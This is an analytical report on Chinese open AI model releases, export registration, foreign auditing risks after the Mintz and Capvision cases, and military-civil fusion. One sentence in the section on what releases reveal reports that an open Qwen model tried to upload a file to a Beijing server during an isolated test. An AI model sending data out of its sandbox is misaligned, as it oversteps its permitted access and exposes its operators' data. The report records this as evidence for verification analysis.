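The most obvious reason Chinese companies release open models is to win users abroad, some of whom later pay for other services. Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, gives figures from Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. The platform recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

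Alibaba's own figure is more than 3 billion downloads, partly because it includes other platforms such as China's ModelScope. Fortune (2026) says these took place over six months, while CCPIT calls the figure a cumulative total. Neither figure measures the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same model many times.

VnExpress' *Tại sao công ty Trung Quốc 'cho không' mô hình AI?* (2026) counts 178 open models from Chinese companies in the first seven months of 2026. According to Hugging Face data in TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), the largest new Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in most months. More than 80% of the Chinese models above 20 billion parameters had permissive licences, so other companies can adapt them and sell the result.

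Open models are also easier to trust. A foreign bank that would never send customer data to a server in China can download a model, test it, and then run it on its own computers. Hugging Face (2026) says that organisations using only closed systems often pay more and have less freedom to customise them. When Alibaba and MiniMax announced new open models in August 2026, the state-run Global Times said the companies aimed to lower costs and reduce barriers for developers (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

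Publishing also helps companies recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that engineers feel a sense of achievement when others follow their work, and that giving work away makes a company more attractive. On 20 October 2026, four days after the draft export rules appeared, DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, and disclosed that one chip earned $38 an hour, according to headlines in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

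Companies that publish also have political support. In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi placed open source under the first of four principles, as a way to speed innovation and spread its benefits. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over five years. Under his second principle, security, he called for laws, technical monitoring and early warning systems to prevent misuse, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. An official could cite the speech to support publishing a model or to block it.

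### The first registrations under the new export rules

Late on 22 October 2026, the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The post was also a response to critics who asked whether Beijing was turning against openness.

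In Stan's translation, the companies "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights, which sounds like official approval. In the Chinese text in 第一财经, they "completed" open release and overseas licensing, with no mention of rights. The Chinese wording fits the temporary rules better, since those rules require registration but not a licence.

MiniMax registered "some recently released and upcoming models" for both open release and overseas licensing, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The article does not identify the models or describe what DeepSeek registered. If MiniMax registered upcoming models, the ministry learned about them before foreign users did.

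Both companies completed the procedure within six days of the announcement. It may take longer for firms that state media have no interest in promoting. The founder of one start-up told 财联社 that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and that he expected more of them to register now.

### What a release reveals

Outsiders who test released weights sometimes find things the developer did not mention. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment (Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

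Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example of a large open release. Foreigners could use it through an API from 23 October 2026, and Moonshot promised that day to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi site lists the model's approximate size and how much text it can handle at once.

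| Subject | What outsiders can learn from the release | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | About 3 trillion parameters, a limit of 1 million tokens of input, and the structure of the network | Which designs Moonshot tried and dropped |
| Ability | Moonshot's test scores, which others can check | How well its unreleased models perform |
| Training data | Moonshot's statement that it cut hacking data | The data itself, including what Moonshot cut |
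| Cost | The API price: $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output | The total computing used, including failed runs |
| Customers | Who builds on the model publicly | Whether a state body has its own version |

Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Outsiders can check whether the public model is poor at hacking, but they cannot tell from the released weights whether Moonshot also has a version trained with that data. Such a version would interest a foreign intelligence service more than the public one.

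Training compute is also hard to work out from a release without knowing the number of training tokens. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, uses 71 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). At six operations per active parameter per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 8.5 × 10^24 operations, and 60 trillion tokens would take about 2.6 × 10^25.

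Some developers publish how much compute they used to train a model. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, listed 14.8 trillion training tokens, 2.788 million chip-hours and an estimated cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek said the cost covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. Even this unusually open report therefore gives the compute for one model, not the company's total.

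### What company filings add

MiniMax and Zhipu now have to publish accounts, as Alibaba does, because they listed on the Hong Kong exchange in January 2026. The three companies' filings give revenue, losses, research spending and the main business risks, and auditors check the annual figures. An analyst could reasonably ask what a company had spent the money on if its computing costs rose sharply without a new product to explain them.

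Company accounts are not detailed enough to show whether a company is running a secret AI project. They combine the costs of many projects, and companies do not have to name every customer. Alibaba would find it especially easy to hide the costs of a secret project, because it also runs a large cloud business and online shops. Since July 2025, Chinese regulators have also let companies listed on mainland exchanges leave out information that involves state secrets.

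DeepSeek is private and publishes no such accounts. It reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026, according to Stan. If it sold shares to the public, outsiders would learn much more about its finances, though probably little about any classified contracts.

### Have the leading companies begun to hold back their best models?

On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, but promised to make smaller versions available soon (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but PyTorchKR points out that Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first model in the Max line with public weights. Alibaba has therefore returned to its usual practice of withholding Max weights after one exception. If Xi's July speech persuaded the company to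 open Qwen3.8-Max, as The Strategist suggested, the effect did not extend to Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep Qwen4-Max closed. On the company's own test of office work, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with the previous model to $1.67. If Alibaba published the weights, other cloud companies could offer the same savings. The export rules are a less likely explanation, because Moonshot released a larger model while the same registration requirement was in force.

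Qwen4-Max is closed but not secret, since foreigners can test it through the API. It is also not clearly the best Chinese model. Alibaba published results comparing it with other models on 16 benchmarks, and it came first on only four. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5 while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

Moonshot's release is stronger evidence about official policy than Alibaba's decision. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, according to Willison. Three American flagships, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. By late October it was much harder to argue that open release is safe because American models are better, yet officials did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

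ByteDance and Alibaba keep their strongest models behind an API, but Moonshot publishes its flagship, so the leading companies are not retreating from openness as a group. Outsiders cannot tell from these choices how good the companies' internal models are. Every developer has a finished model for at least a short time before the public does, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether that time was two weeks or six months.

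### Would commercial incentives survive a direct order?

A company directly ordered to stop publishing would almost certainly obey, as Meta and Manus did when Chinese authorities told them to undo their deal. AI developers depend on officials for permits and, in some cases, for approval of their engineers' travel.

Commerce has more influence earlier, when officials are deciding whether to give such an order. A ban on all open releases would push foreign developers towards American or European models and undercut Xi's offer to share AI with developing countries. Chinese start-ups that cannot afford enough chips to serve the whole world would lose one of their main ways of reaching foreign users. Beijing could not recover weights that people had already downloaded, so it would accept these losses to keep only future models at home.

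Officials could do much less commercial damage than a general closure would by asking one company to delay one model, or to remove a dangerous ability before publishing it. The company could go on selling access through its API, which the draft export rules do not restrict, and could describe the decision as commercial. Observers abroad could not tell from Alibaba's handling of Qwen4-Max whether an official had intervened. Commercial incentives therefore make a general closure unlikely for now, but they are a poor guide to whether officials will hold back a particular model.

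### A secret programme beside open releases

A company can publish one model and train another in secret, because the published weights contain no record of the secret model. How well the company could hide that model depends mostly on how much computing the work needs.

The hypothetical model used to test the export rules, with 60 billion active parameters, needed about 1.4 × 10^25 operations to train. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the training run would take about 9.7 million chip-hours, or about 40 days on 10,000 chips. A start-up with only 10,000 chips would have to stop almost all other work on them, and its customers would probably notice slower service or a late release. A company with 200,000 chips would need just 5% of them, and few outsiders would notice. Slower chips would lengthen the run in both cases.

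Tuning an existing model takes far less computing than training one. If the start-up tuned the same model on 2 billion tokens of secret government records, it would need about 500 chip-hours, or five hours on 100 chips. The work would not show up in the start-up's releases or accounts.

Steady open releases are therefore fairly good evidence that a small company has not moved most of its chips to a secret training run. They are weak evidence about a company as large as Alibaba, and almost no evidence about secret tuning. For a start-up, the most useful warning sign would be a long gap between releases while it kept buying chips and hiring engineers, although a failed training run could also cause one.

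## What happened to Mintz, Bain and Capvision, and what it means for foreign auditors

A large company's model releases and accounts would probably not reveal a secret AI programme, so anyone looking for one would have to question people or examine records in China. In 2023, Chinese authorities acted against three consulting firms that gathered information for private clients. Only months earlier, the authorities had let American inspectors read the files of Chinese companies' auditors, including those on sensitive industries.

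### The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law

The revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other material "related to national security or interests", in the National People's Congress' English text. The law firm Pillsbury reads this as giving such material the same protection as state secrets. The law does not define which documents relate to national security.

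How someone gets the material also matters. The clause covers stealing, "spying out", and illegally buying or providing, so reading a published paper is safe. But the law does not explain how a foreigner may lawfully ask for unpublished material. A researcher who paid an employee for a data centre's electricity records could not know in advance how officials would treat the purchase. The clause could apply even if the researcher had no link to an intelligence service, because it covers any foreign organisation or individual, and Chinese people who work with them.

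State security officers have these powers under the revised law:

| Power | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Check identity papers and ask questions | Nobody, if the officer shows a work certificate |
| Inspect electronic devices | Head of a city-level bureau or higher |
| Read and take documents and data | Head of a city-level bureau or higher |
| Search people, belongings and premises | Head of a city-level bureau or higher |
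| Summon someone for up to 8 hours, or 24 in complex and serious cases | Head of the department handling the case |
| Stop a suspect of any nationality from leaving China | A provincial bureau or higher |

Officers need to suspect involvement in espionage before they search an office. But they can inspect the devices and take the documents of any "relevant" person, so an auditor might have to hand over a laptop because of something a client did.

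Under the National People's Congress text, espionage too minor to be a crime carries up to 15 days' detention and a fine. Anyone who knowingly gives a spy information, labour or premises faces the same penalties. People can challenge a fine, first through an official review and then in court. A foreigner whom the state security ministry deports has no appeal and cannot return for ten years.

### Mintz Group

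Mintz is an American due diligence firm, which checks companies and people for clients who may do business with them. In March 2023, Beijing's public security bureau raided the firm's office in the city, according to The Independent's *China frees staff of US consulting firm after two years in prison*. Mintz announced on 24 March that the authorities had detained five employees, all Chinese nationals, and closed the office. It had received no legal notice of a case against it (Hong Kong Free Press' *US due diligence firm Mintz Group says 5 Chinese staff in Beijing* (2023)). Days after the raid, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the firm was suspected of "illegal business operations".

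In July, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics made a more specific finding, that Mintz had carried out "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval in 37 projects between March 2019 and July 2022, as CNN (2023) reported. The bureau confiscated 5.34 million yuan in proceeds and fined Mintz the same amount, according to Insurance Journal's *China Fines US Firm Mintz $1.5M for ‘Unapproved’ Work* (2023). The proceeds averaged about 144,000 yuan, or $20,000, per project, so these were fairly small jobs. Michigan Public (2025) noted that it is not clear what statistics Mintz had collected.

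Global Times' *China’s penalties on Mintz Group in accordance with laws, regulations* called talk of a crackdown on information-gathering "nonsense" and cited the statistics rules. Those rules may justify the fine, but they do not explain why the authorities held five Mintz employees for so long. On 25 March 2025, Mintz said that all five were free, without saying when they had left detention. Fortune's *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies* (2025) described their release as an apparent attempt to attract foreign firms, after foreign investment in China fell to its lowest level in more than three decades. Mintz has closed its operations in Beijing and Hong Kong.

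### Bain & Company

In April 2023, police questioned staff at the Shanghai offices of Bain, a large American management consultancy. CBS News' *As China raids U.S. businesses and arrests workers* called it a raid. CNN's report mentions no detentions, penalty or stated reason. Because so little is public, the case mainly shows that police may question a prominent foreign firm's staff without publicly explaining why.

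### Capvision

Capvision, which has headquarters in Shanghai and New York, runs an expert network, a service whose clients pay to interview people who know an industry well. On 8 May 2023, the state broadcaster CCTV devoted a prime-time programme to a state security investigation of the firm. The East is Read translated the programme and a provincial report in *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision*. In Suzhou, state security officers had visited Capvision's office with the city's market regulator and statistics bureau. Other teams acted at the same time in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen.

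According to CCTV, Capvision had more than 300,000 experts in its database, including thousands from the defence industry. From 2017 to 2020, the company received more than $70 million from over a hundred foreign companies. CCTV said that some of its foreign clients had close ties to foreign governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies. The programme accused staff of offering experts more money for sensitive answers and of letting some use false names.

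Its main example was a senior researcher surnamed Han, who held a classified post at a state-owned company. Han said he had at first refused to discuss a product's costs and profit margin, which he regarded as trade secrets, and that Capvision then offered him double the fee. He then gave more than a hundred consultations and downloaded nearly 5,000 internal files. Secrecy officials concluded that he had stolen three state secrets, 13 pieces of intelligence and 18 commercial secrets and passed them to foreigners. He received a six-year prison sentence. A second expert, surnamed Lei, had answered a client's question about the inventory of a military aircraft.

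CBS News noted that the programme offered no hard evidence against Capvision. State media also had a strong incentive to choose the worst cases, so Han's file downloads reveal little about ordinary Capvision interviews. His first refusal is more relevant to AI researchers. A foreign analyst might well ask an engineer what a training run cost, and would probably consider it a business question.

The foreign ministry said the Suzhou raid was meant to safeguard national security and development interests (RTHK (2023)). Later in 2023, Capvision said it had passed a security inspection overseen by the government and had "plugged the loopholes". Liu and Chang (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the firm was operating normally again.

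### All three cases began under older laws

The Mintz raid came before the legislature adopted the revised Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the Capvision raids came before it took effect that July. CBS News linked the raids to "a new security law". If that meant the revised Counter-Espionage Law, officials could not yet have been using it.

In the Mintz case, the bureau relied on two statistics regulations. A state security officer in Suzhou cited the Counter-Espionage Law against consulting firms, but the 2014 version was still in force. Han's conviction covered intelligence as well as state secrets, so passing unclassified information to foreigners could already be a crime.

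The revision therefore widened an existing risk and made it harder to judge. Police had already raided a foreign auditing firm in 2021, when it was working on investigations related to Xinjiang, according to Michigan Public. A lawyer advising an AI auditor would need to look well beyond the Counter-Espionage Law, since authorities fined Mintz $1.5 million under the rules on surveys.

### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit files

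The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever the firms are based. China obstructed the PCAOB's work in the country for more than a decade. RPC's *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* traces the stalemate to 2012, when American authorities began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms. Chinese rules on state secrets restricted sending audit papers abroad. Winston & Strawn (2022) adds that Chinese law generally prohibited foreign securities regulators from conducting inspections in China.

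In 2020, the US Congress passed a law that would ban trading in the shares of the companies concerned if China obstructed the inspectors for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*.

The PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists its three main terms:

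- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Inspectors see complete audit papers and can keep what they need.
- They can interview anyone who worked on the audits.

The two governments described the deal differently. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* noted that American officials said it allowed no withholding or redaction. The Chinese summary mentioned "special data protection measures", but outsiders could not check what those were, because the deal's full text was not public when Hogan Lovells compared the two accounts.

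More than 30 PCAOB staff carried out the first inspections in Hong Kong over nine weeks from September to November 2022, according to a second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022). They examined eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB deliberately included kinds of audit that China had previously closed to inspectors, such as those of large state-owned enterprises. Inspectors read thousands of unredacted pages, and the Chinese authorities delivered copies on time in two batches. China's securities regulator also arranged for witnesses to testify. The South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

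On 15 December 2022, the PCAOB concluded that it had obtained complete access, which removed the immediate threat of a trading ban. It published its first inspection reports on these firms in May 2023 and has since fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

China also revised its confidentiality rules for companies that list abroad. The 2009 version required Chinese regulators to lead on-site inspections, or foreign regulators to rely on their findings. The new version dropped this requirement and sends foreign inspection requests through official cooperation channels. Four bodies, including the secrecy administration, issued it, and it took effect on 31 March 2023 (Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023)). Officials had published a draft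 in April 2022, but the Hong Kong inspections were over before the final rules appeared, so the old rules did not prevent the inspections once China's leaders had decided to cooperate.

The arrangement has lasted, and inspectors now work on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong. But in February 2026, Paul Atkins, who chairs the US securities regulator, said the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched an inspection in Shanghai. It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

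### How far the comparison holds for AI

The most obvious difference between these inspections and the work of the raided firms is that the PCAOB came under an agreement with two Chinese government bodies. Mintz and Capvision worked for private clients, and officials said Mintz lacked a required approval.

The PCAOB, however, could threaten Chinese companies with the loss of a very valuable market. That would matter to Alibaba, but much less to DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax, which are not listed in New York. Its inspectors were also checking the work of accountants, and an audit file, like published accounts, need not reveal what a company trained on its chips. Even a complete audit file would not contain secret material that a company had kept from its auditor.

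The agreement is therefore good evidence that Beijing can open sensitive records to foreign officials when it wants to, but weaker evidence that it would open an AI laboratory, especially if it could refuse without serious consequences.

**Commercial auditors** are safest when the Chinese developer hires them. The developer then chooses what to show and can share its own trade secrets, but not a ministry's secrets, and data rules may still prevent the auditor from taking files abroad. An auditor working for a foreign investor without the developer's knowledge is in a position much closer to Mintz's. If the investor wants to know how many advanced chips each of ten Chinese AI companies owns, officials could call the work an unapproved statistical investigation, and might also argue that the figures concern national security. Mintz said it was licensed to do legitimate business in China, but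 this did not protect it.

**Academic evaluators** can avoid most of the danger by testing open-weight models at home. The risk starts when they ask people in China for unpublished facts. The Counter-Espionage Law makes no exception for universities, and a person can "spy out" information without paying for it, although paying an engineer would look more like Capvision's business. A grant from a foreign intelligence agency would add to the risk, because a separate clause covers any activity endangering China's security that such an agency funds. Ordinary questions after a conference talk are far less risky, unless the evaluator presses for details the speaker has declined to give.

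**Officials sent under a treaty** would have the PCAOB's experience as a precedent. The Counter-Espionage Law has no express exemption for foreign inspectors, but records that Chinese authorities hand over under an agreement are hard to describe as stolen or illegally provided. An inspector who privately asked an engineer about a project outside the agreement's scope could lose that protection.

Official status is not enough to get access without such an agreement. In July 2026, members of a commission that advises the US Congress visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, the first trip of its kind since 2019 (Li (2026), in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip*). They could not get meetings with some of China's leading technology companies, according to 王 (2026), in *The Uninvited Inspectors*, a commentary on a Chinese state news site. The commission had recommended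 tighter export controls the year before, so the companies had little reason to welcome it.

### The risk to Chinese staff and sources

In the Mintz and Capvision cases, the people known to have been detained or imprisoned were Chinese. A foreign auditor in trouble may also face detention or an exit ban, but could be deported instead. A Chinese colleague has no foreign government to ask for help, and may have family and a career in the same city as the investigators.

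Chinese staff also have legal duties that could conflict with their duties to their employer. In an espionage investigation, they must answer truthfully and may not refuse to provide evidence. Someone who knows of espionage crimes and refuses to provide information can be detained for up to ten days, even if the refusal is not a crime. An auditor therefore cannot promise a source in China that a local assistant will keep the source's name secret. Officers can also take documents and inspect devices, so the auditor's own notes could also expose the name.

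An official agreement would reduce the risk for staff who assist an inspection, and for witnesses whose testimony the Chinese authorities have approved. It would do less to protect an engineer who wanted to report a hidden training run. In the 2022 inspections, the PCAOB gave the Chinese securities regulator a list of the witnesses it wanted, and the regulator arranged for them to appear. That worked for accountants explaining their files, but such an engineer probably wouldn't speak freely if the authorities knew about the interview.

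## How military-civil fusion connects companies and the military

Under military-civil fusion, what a Chinese AI company does for the PLA can range from selling it translation software to sharing a laboratory with an arms maker. Often only part of the work is secret.

### How the policy grew and the phrase faded

In 1978, Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown's CSET. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy, and the commission he has chaired since 2017 is meant to make ministries, provinces and the PLA follow one plan.

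Chinese officials have since used the phrase less often, at least in public, and now tend to speak of an "integrated national strategic system". McFaul and colleagues say that the reasons are unclear but that Beijing's goals for the defence sector have stayed the same. A search of recent Chinese documents for "military-civil fusion" will therefore miss projects that the same search might have found in 2018.

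### What companies give and what they get

| Channel | What a company gives | What it receives | What becomes secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Products, software or research | Payment, and a chance of further contracts | Technical requirements and military use, sometimes the whole contract |
| Secrecy qualifications and production licences | Vetted staff, secured premises, access for official reviewers | Permission to do classified or weapons work | Work on classified contracts |
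| Joint laboratories | Researchers and methods | Defence expertise, and sometimes data | Military data and results based on it |
| State investment funds | A stake in the company | Capital and official backing | Nothing, unless classified work follows |
| Standards | Engineers' time and technical details | Products that fit military systems | Restricted military standards |
| Talent programmes | Staff time and training | Experienced recruits and contacts | What people learned in classified posts |
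| Military use of open-weight models | Only the weights it has already published | Usually nothing | The tuned version and its uses |

**Procurement** is the channel with the best public evidence. A supplier that does well in an open tender may gain access to contracts that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. These contracts can pay better than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers can also get subsidies. The PLA often publishes the supplier's name and the price while withholding details of the equipment, as in one award for a "Ground Control Simulation System for a Certain Type of UAV" (drone).

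A **secrecy qualification** shows that a company can protect classified material. A company needs a **production licence** from the defence industry regulator before it develops or makes certain listed weapons and components. Officials shortened that list in the 2010s to let more private firms take part. A company selling the PLA ordinary office software would normally need neither the qualification nor the licence.

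Military suppliers can still be visible. The drone maker Chengdu JOUAV won 12 contracts in the CSET study, yet it trades on the Shanghai exchange and advertises sales in 40 countries. A company can also do its military work through a separate firm. iFlytek Digital, the private supplier with the most awards, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its stake to a group ultimately owned by iFlytek executives. An auditor who examined only iFlytek's accounts after the sale could miss iFlytek Digital's military contracts.

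**Joint laboratories** bring a company closer to military problems than an ordinary sale does. In January 2018, Baidu and a Nanjing institute of the state arms maker China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) set up a joint laboratory for intelligent command and control. The institute later won five of the contracts in the CSET study, including one worth $5.1 million for a big-data information system. A joint laboratory is good evidence of cooperation, but Baidu could work on command software there without using the institute's data to train its main language model.

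State investment funds and talent programmes both mattered to Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016. Its founder had been a deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft institute, where he helped design two fighter jets. The company soon received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. It then sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. The founder's career shows that people and knowledge also move from the defence industry to private firms.

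**Standards** are a slower channel. If civilian and military engineers agree on common data formats or connectors, the PLA can use a commercial product without redesigning it. This makes later purchases easier but gives the PLA no control over which AI models a company trains.

### What the PLA's published contracts show

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services, published between January 2023 and December 2024. The buyer was usually the PLA and occasionally a state-owned arms maker. The researchers classified the notices with keywords and a language model, and a person resolved disagreements between the two. They defined AI broadly enough to include drones, virtual reality and data processing, so the total is a poor measure of PLA spending on large models.

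About three-quarters of the notices gave a price, and those prices added up to $535.5 million, an average of roughly $256,000. At least one award went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them by what they disclosed about their ownership.

| Type of repeat winner | Share of the 338 organisations | Share of their disclosed contract value | Average award |
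|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that declare no state ownership | 72% | 26% | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 12% | 63% | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 16% | 11% | $161,438 |

Companies that declare no state ownership were a large majority of the repeat winners but received about a quarter of the money. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues call them "nontraditional vendors" and warn that many almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so "private" describes them only approximately.

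These companies won 764 awards, or 27% of all notices, more than either of the other groups. Their true share is probably higher, because the researchers did not classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only once. The biggest individual suppliers were still the traditional ones. CETC alone won 90 contracts, and 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20 awards.

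The private suppliers described in the study mostly sell drones, simulators, satellite image analysis and speech processing. Only five of the 331 repeat winners with a known headquarters are in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The companies that train China's best-known models therefore do not appear to be major suppliers in the PLA's published AI contracts, although they could sell through resellers or under unpublished contracts.

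### What unpublished contracts could hide

The CSET dataset contains no classified documents, and McFaul and colleagues say it almost certainly understates what the defence sector buys. Some notices from the first four months of 2023 are also missing. The published awards are worth a tiny fraction of China's military budget, which outside estimates put at several hundred billion dollars a year.

The gap matters most for contracts relevant to secret frontier AI. The PLA has little reason to hide the purchase of a commercial drone, but if it paid a leading developer to train a model on classified data, it would probably hide the contract, the developer's name and the price. The lack of such an award in the dataset is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

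Public contract awards can still help analysts find secret work, since a company that wins them may later receive unpublished contracts. A company that wins several small tenders, then stops bidding but keeps hiring engineers with security clearance, might have moved on to classified projects. It might also have lost interest in the military market, so an analyst would need other evidence, such as a new secrecy qualification.

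### Military use of DeepSeek and other commercial models

Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Any unit can download DeepSeek's weights. Reuters also reported that Norinco, a state arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. The congressional investigation of November 2026 also found that the PLA was interested in DeepSeek and other open Chinese models.

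The references to DeepSeek come from different units and years, so they are unlikely to reflect one officer's experiment. They are good evidence that the PLA is adapting commercial models, although a tender shows only what a unit wanted to buy, not whether the system worked or reached soldiers.

The PLA's stated needs also suit adapting existing models. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, including requests for decision-support systems, better sensors and software that combines data from different sources. Many of the requests set short deadlines that allow fairly cheap testing, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A supplier could meet such a deadline by tuning an existing model, but probably not by training a frontier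 model from scratch.

If a supplier tuned DeepSeek's public weights on classified radar records, the resulting model would probably be secret, like the model tuned on grid records in the Hangzhou example. DeepSeek might never learn that the military version existed, so asking its staff about military work might not uncover it.

### The Pentagon's case against Alibaba and Baidu

On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The update added 65 entities and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Tencent had been on the list since 2025.

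The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives only brief reasons for designating the two companies. It describes both as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the body that manages the central government's stakes in state-owned enterprises, and as contributors to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It names no contract, product or research project for either.

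The MIIT regulates telecoms and much of Chinese industry, so any large internet company must deal with it. It also oversees the Seven Sons universities, so a company's link to the ministry could involve defence research, but the notice does not describe the link. The entry for JOUAV is more specific, citing a direct affiliation with the PLA and a location in a military-civil fusion zone. The CSET contract data independently supports the claim that JOUAV does business with the military. The notice contains no comparable support for the entries for Alibaba and Baidu.

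The listing may still be lawful, because Congress made affiliation with the MIIT one of the grounds for calling a company a military-civil fusion contributor. But a company can be affiliated with the MIIT without doing any AI work for the PLA.

Both companies rejected the listing the next day. Alibaba said it was neither a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless" (Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026)). Alibaba's claim about the strategy is hard to test because companies do not formally join it.

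Alibaba sued on 23 June in a federal court in California. According to a summary of the complaint by Shenzhen's trade promotion centre, Alibaba said that it supplies no products or services to the military, that its contracts prohibit military use, and that it has never held a qualification or licence for arms production. It also said that it had met Pentagon officials in January and repeatedly asked for the evidence against it, but got no answer.

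The claim about arms licences is useful because Chinese officials could confirm it, and because holding one would have been strong evidence of weapons work. Not holding one proves less, because a company can sell the PLA ordinary cloud services without an arms licence. The ban on military use in Alibaba's contracts also does little to stop a PLA unit from downloading a Qwen model, since many open-weight licences contain no such ban.

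American law discouraged Pentagon contractors from using lobbyists who also worked for listed companies. On 26 October, a judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction ordering the government not to deny contracts to companies for using such lobbyists. The injunction does not settle whether Alibaba has military ties. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that Alibaba remains on the list while its main case continues.

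Courts have looked at the evidence for listing other companies. In August, an appeals court saw merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support its listing, and told a lower court to reconsider. The same month, the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec won an injunction blocking its listing. The Pentagon may have stronger evidence about Alibaba in classified files, but the public cannot assess it.

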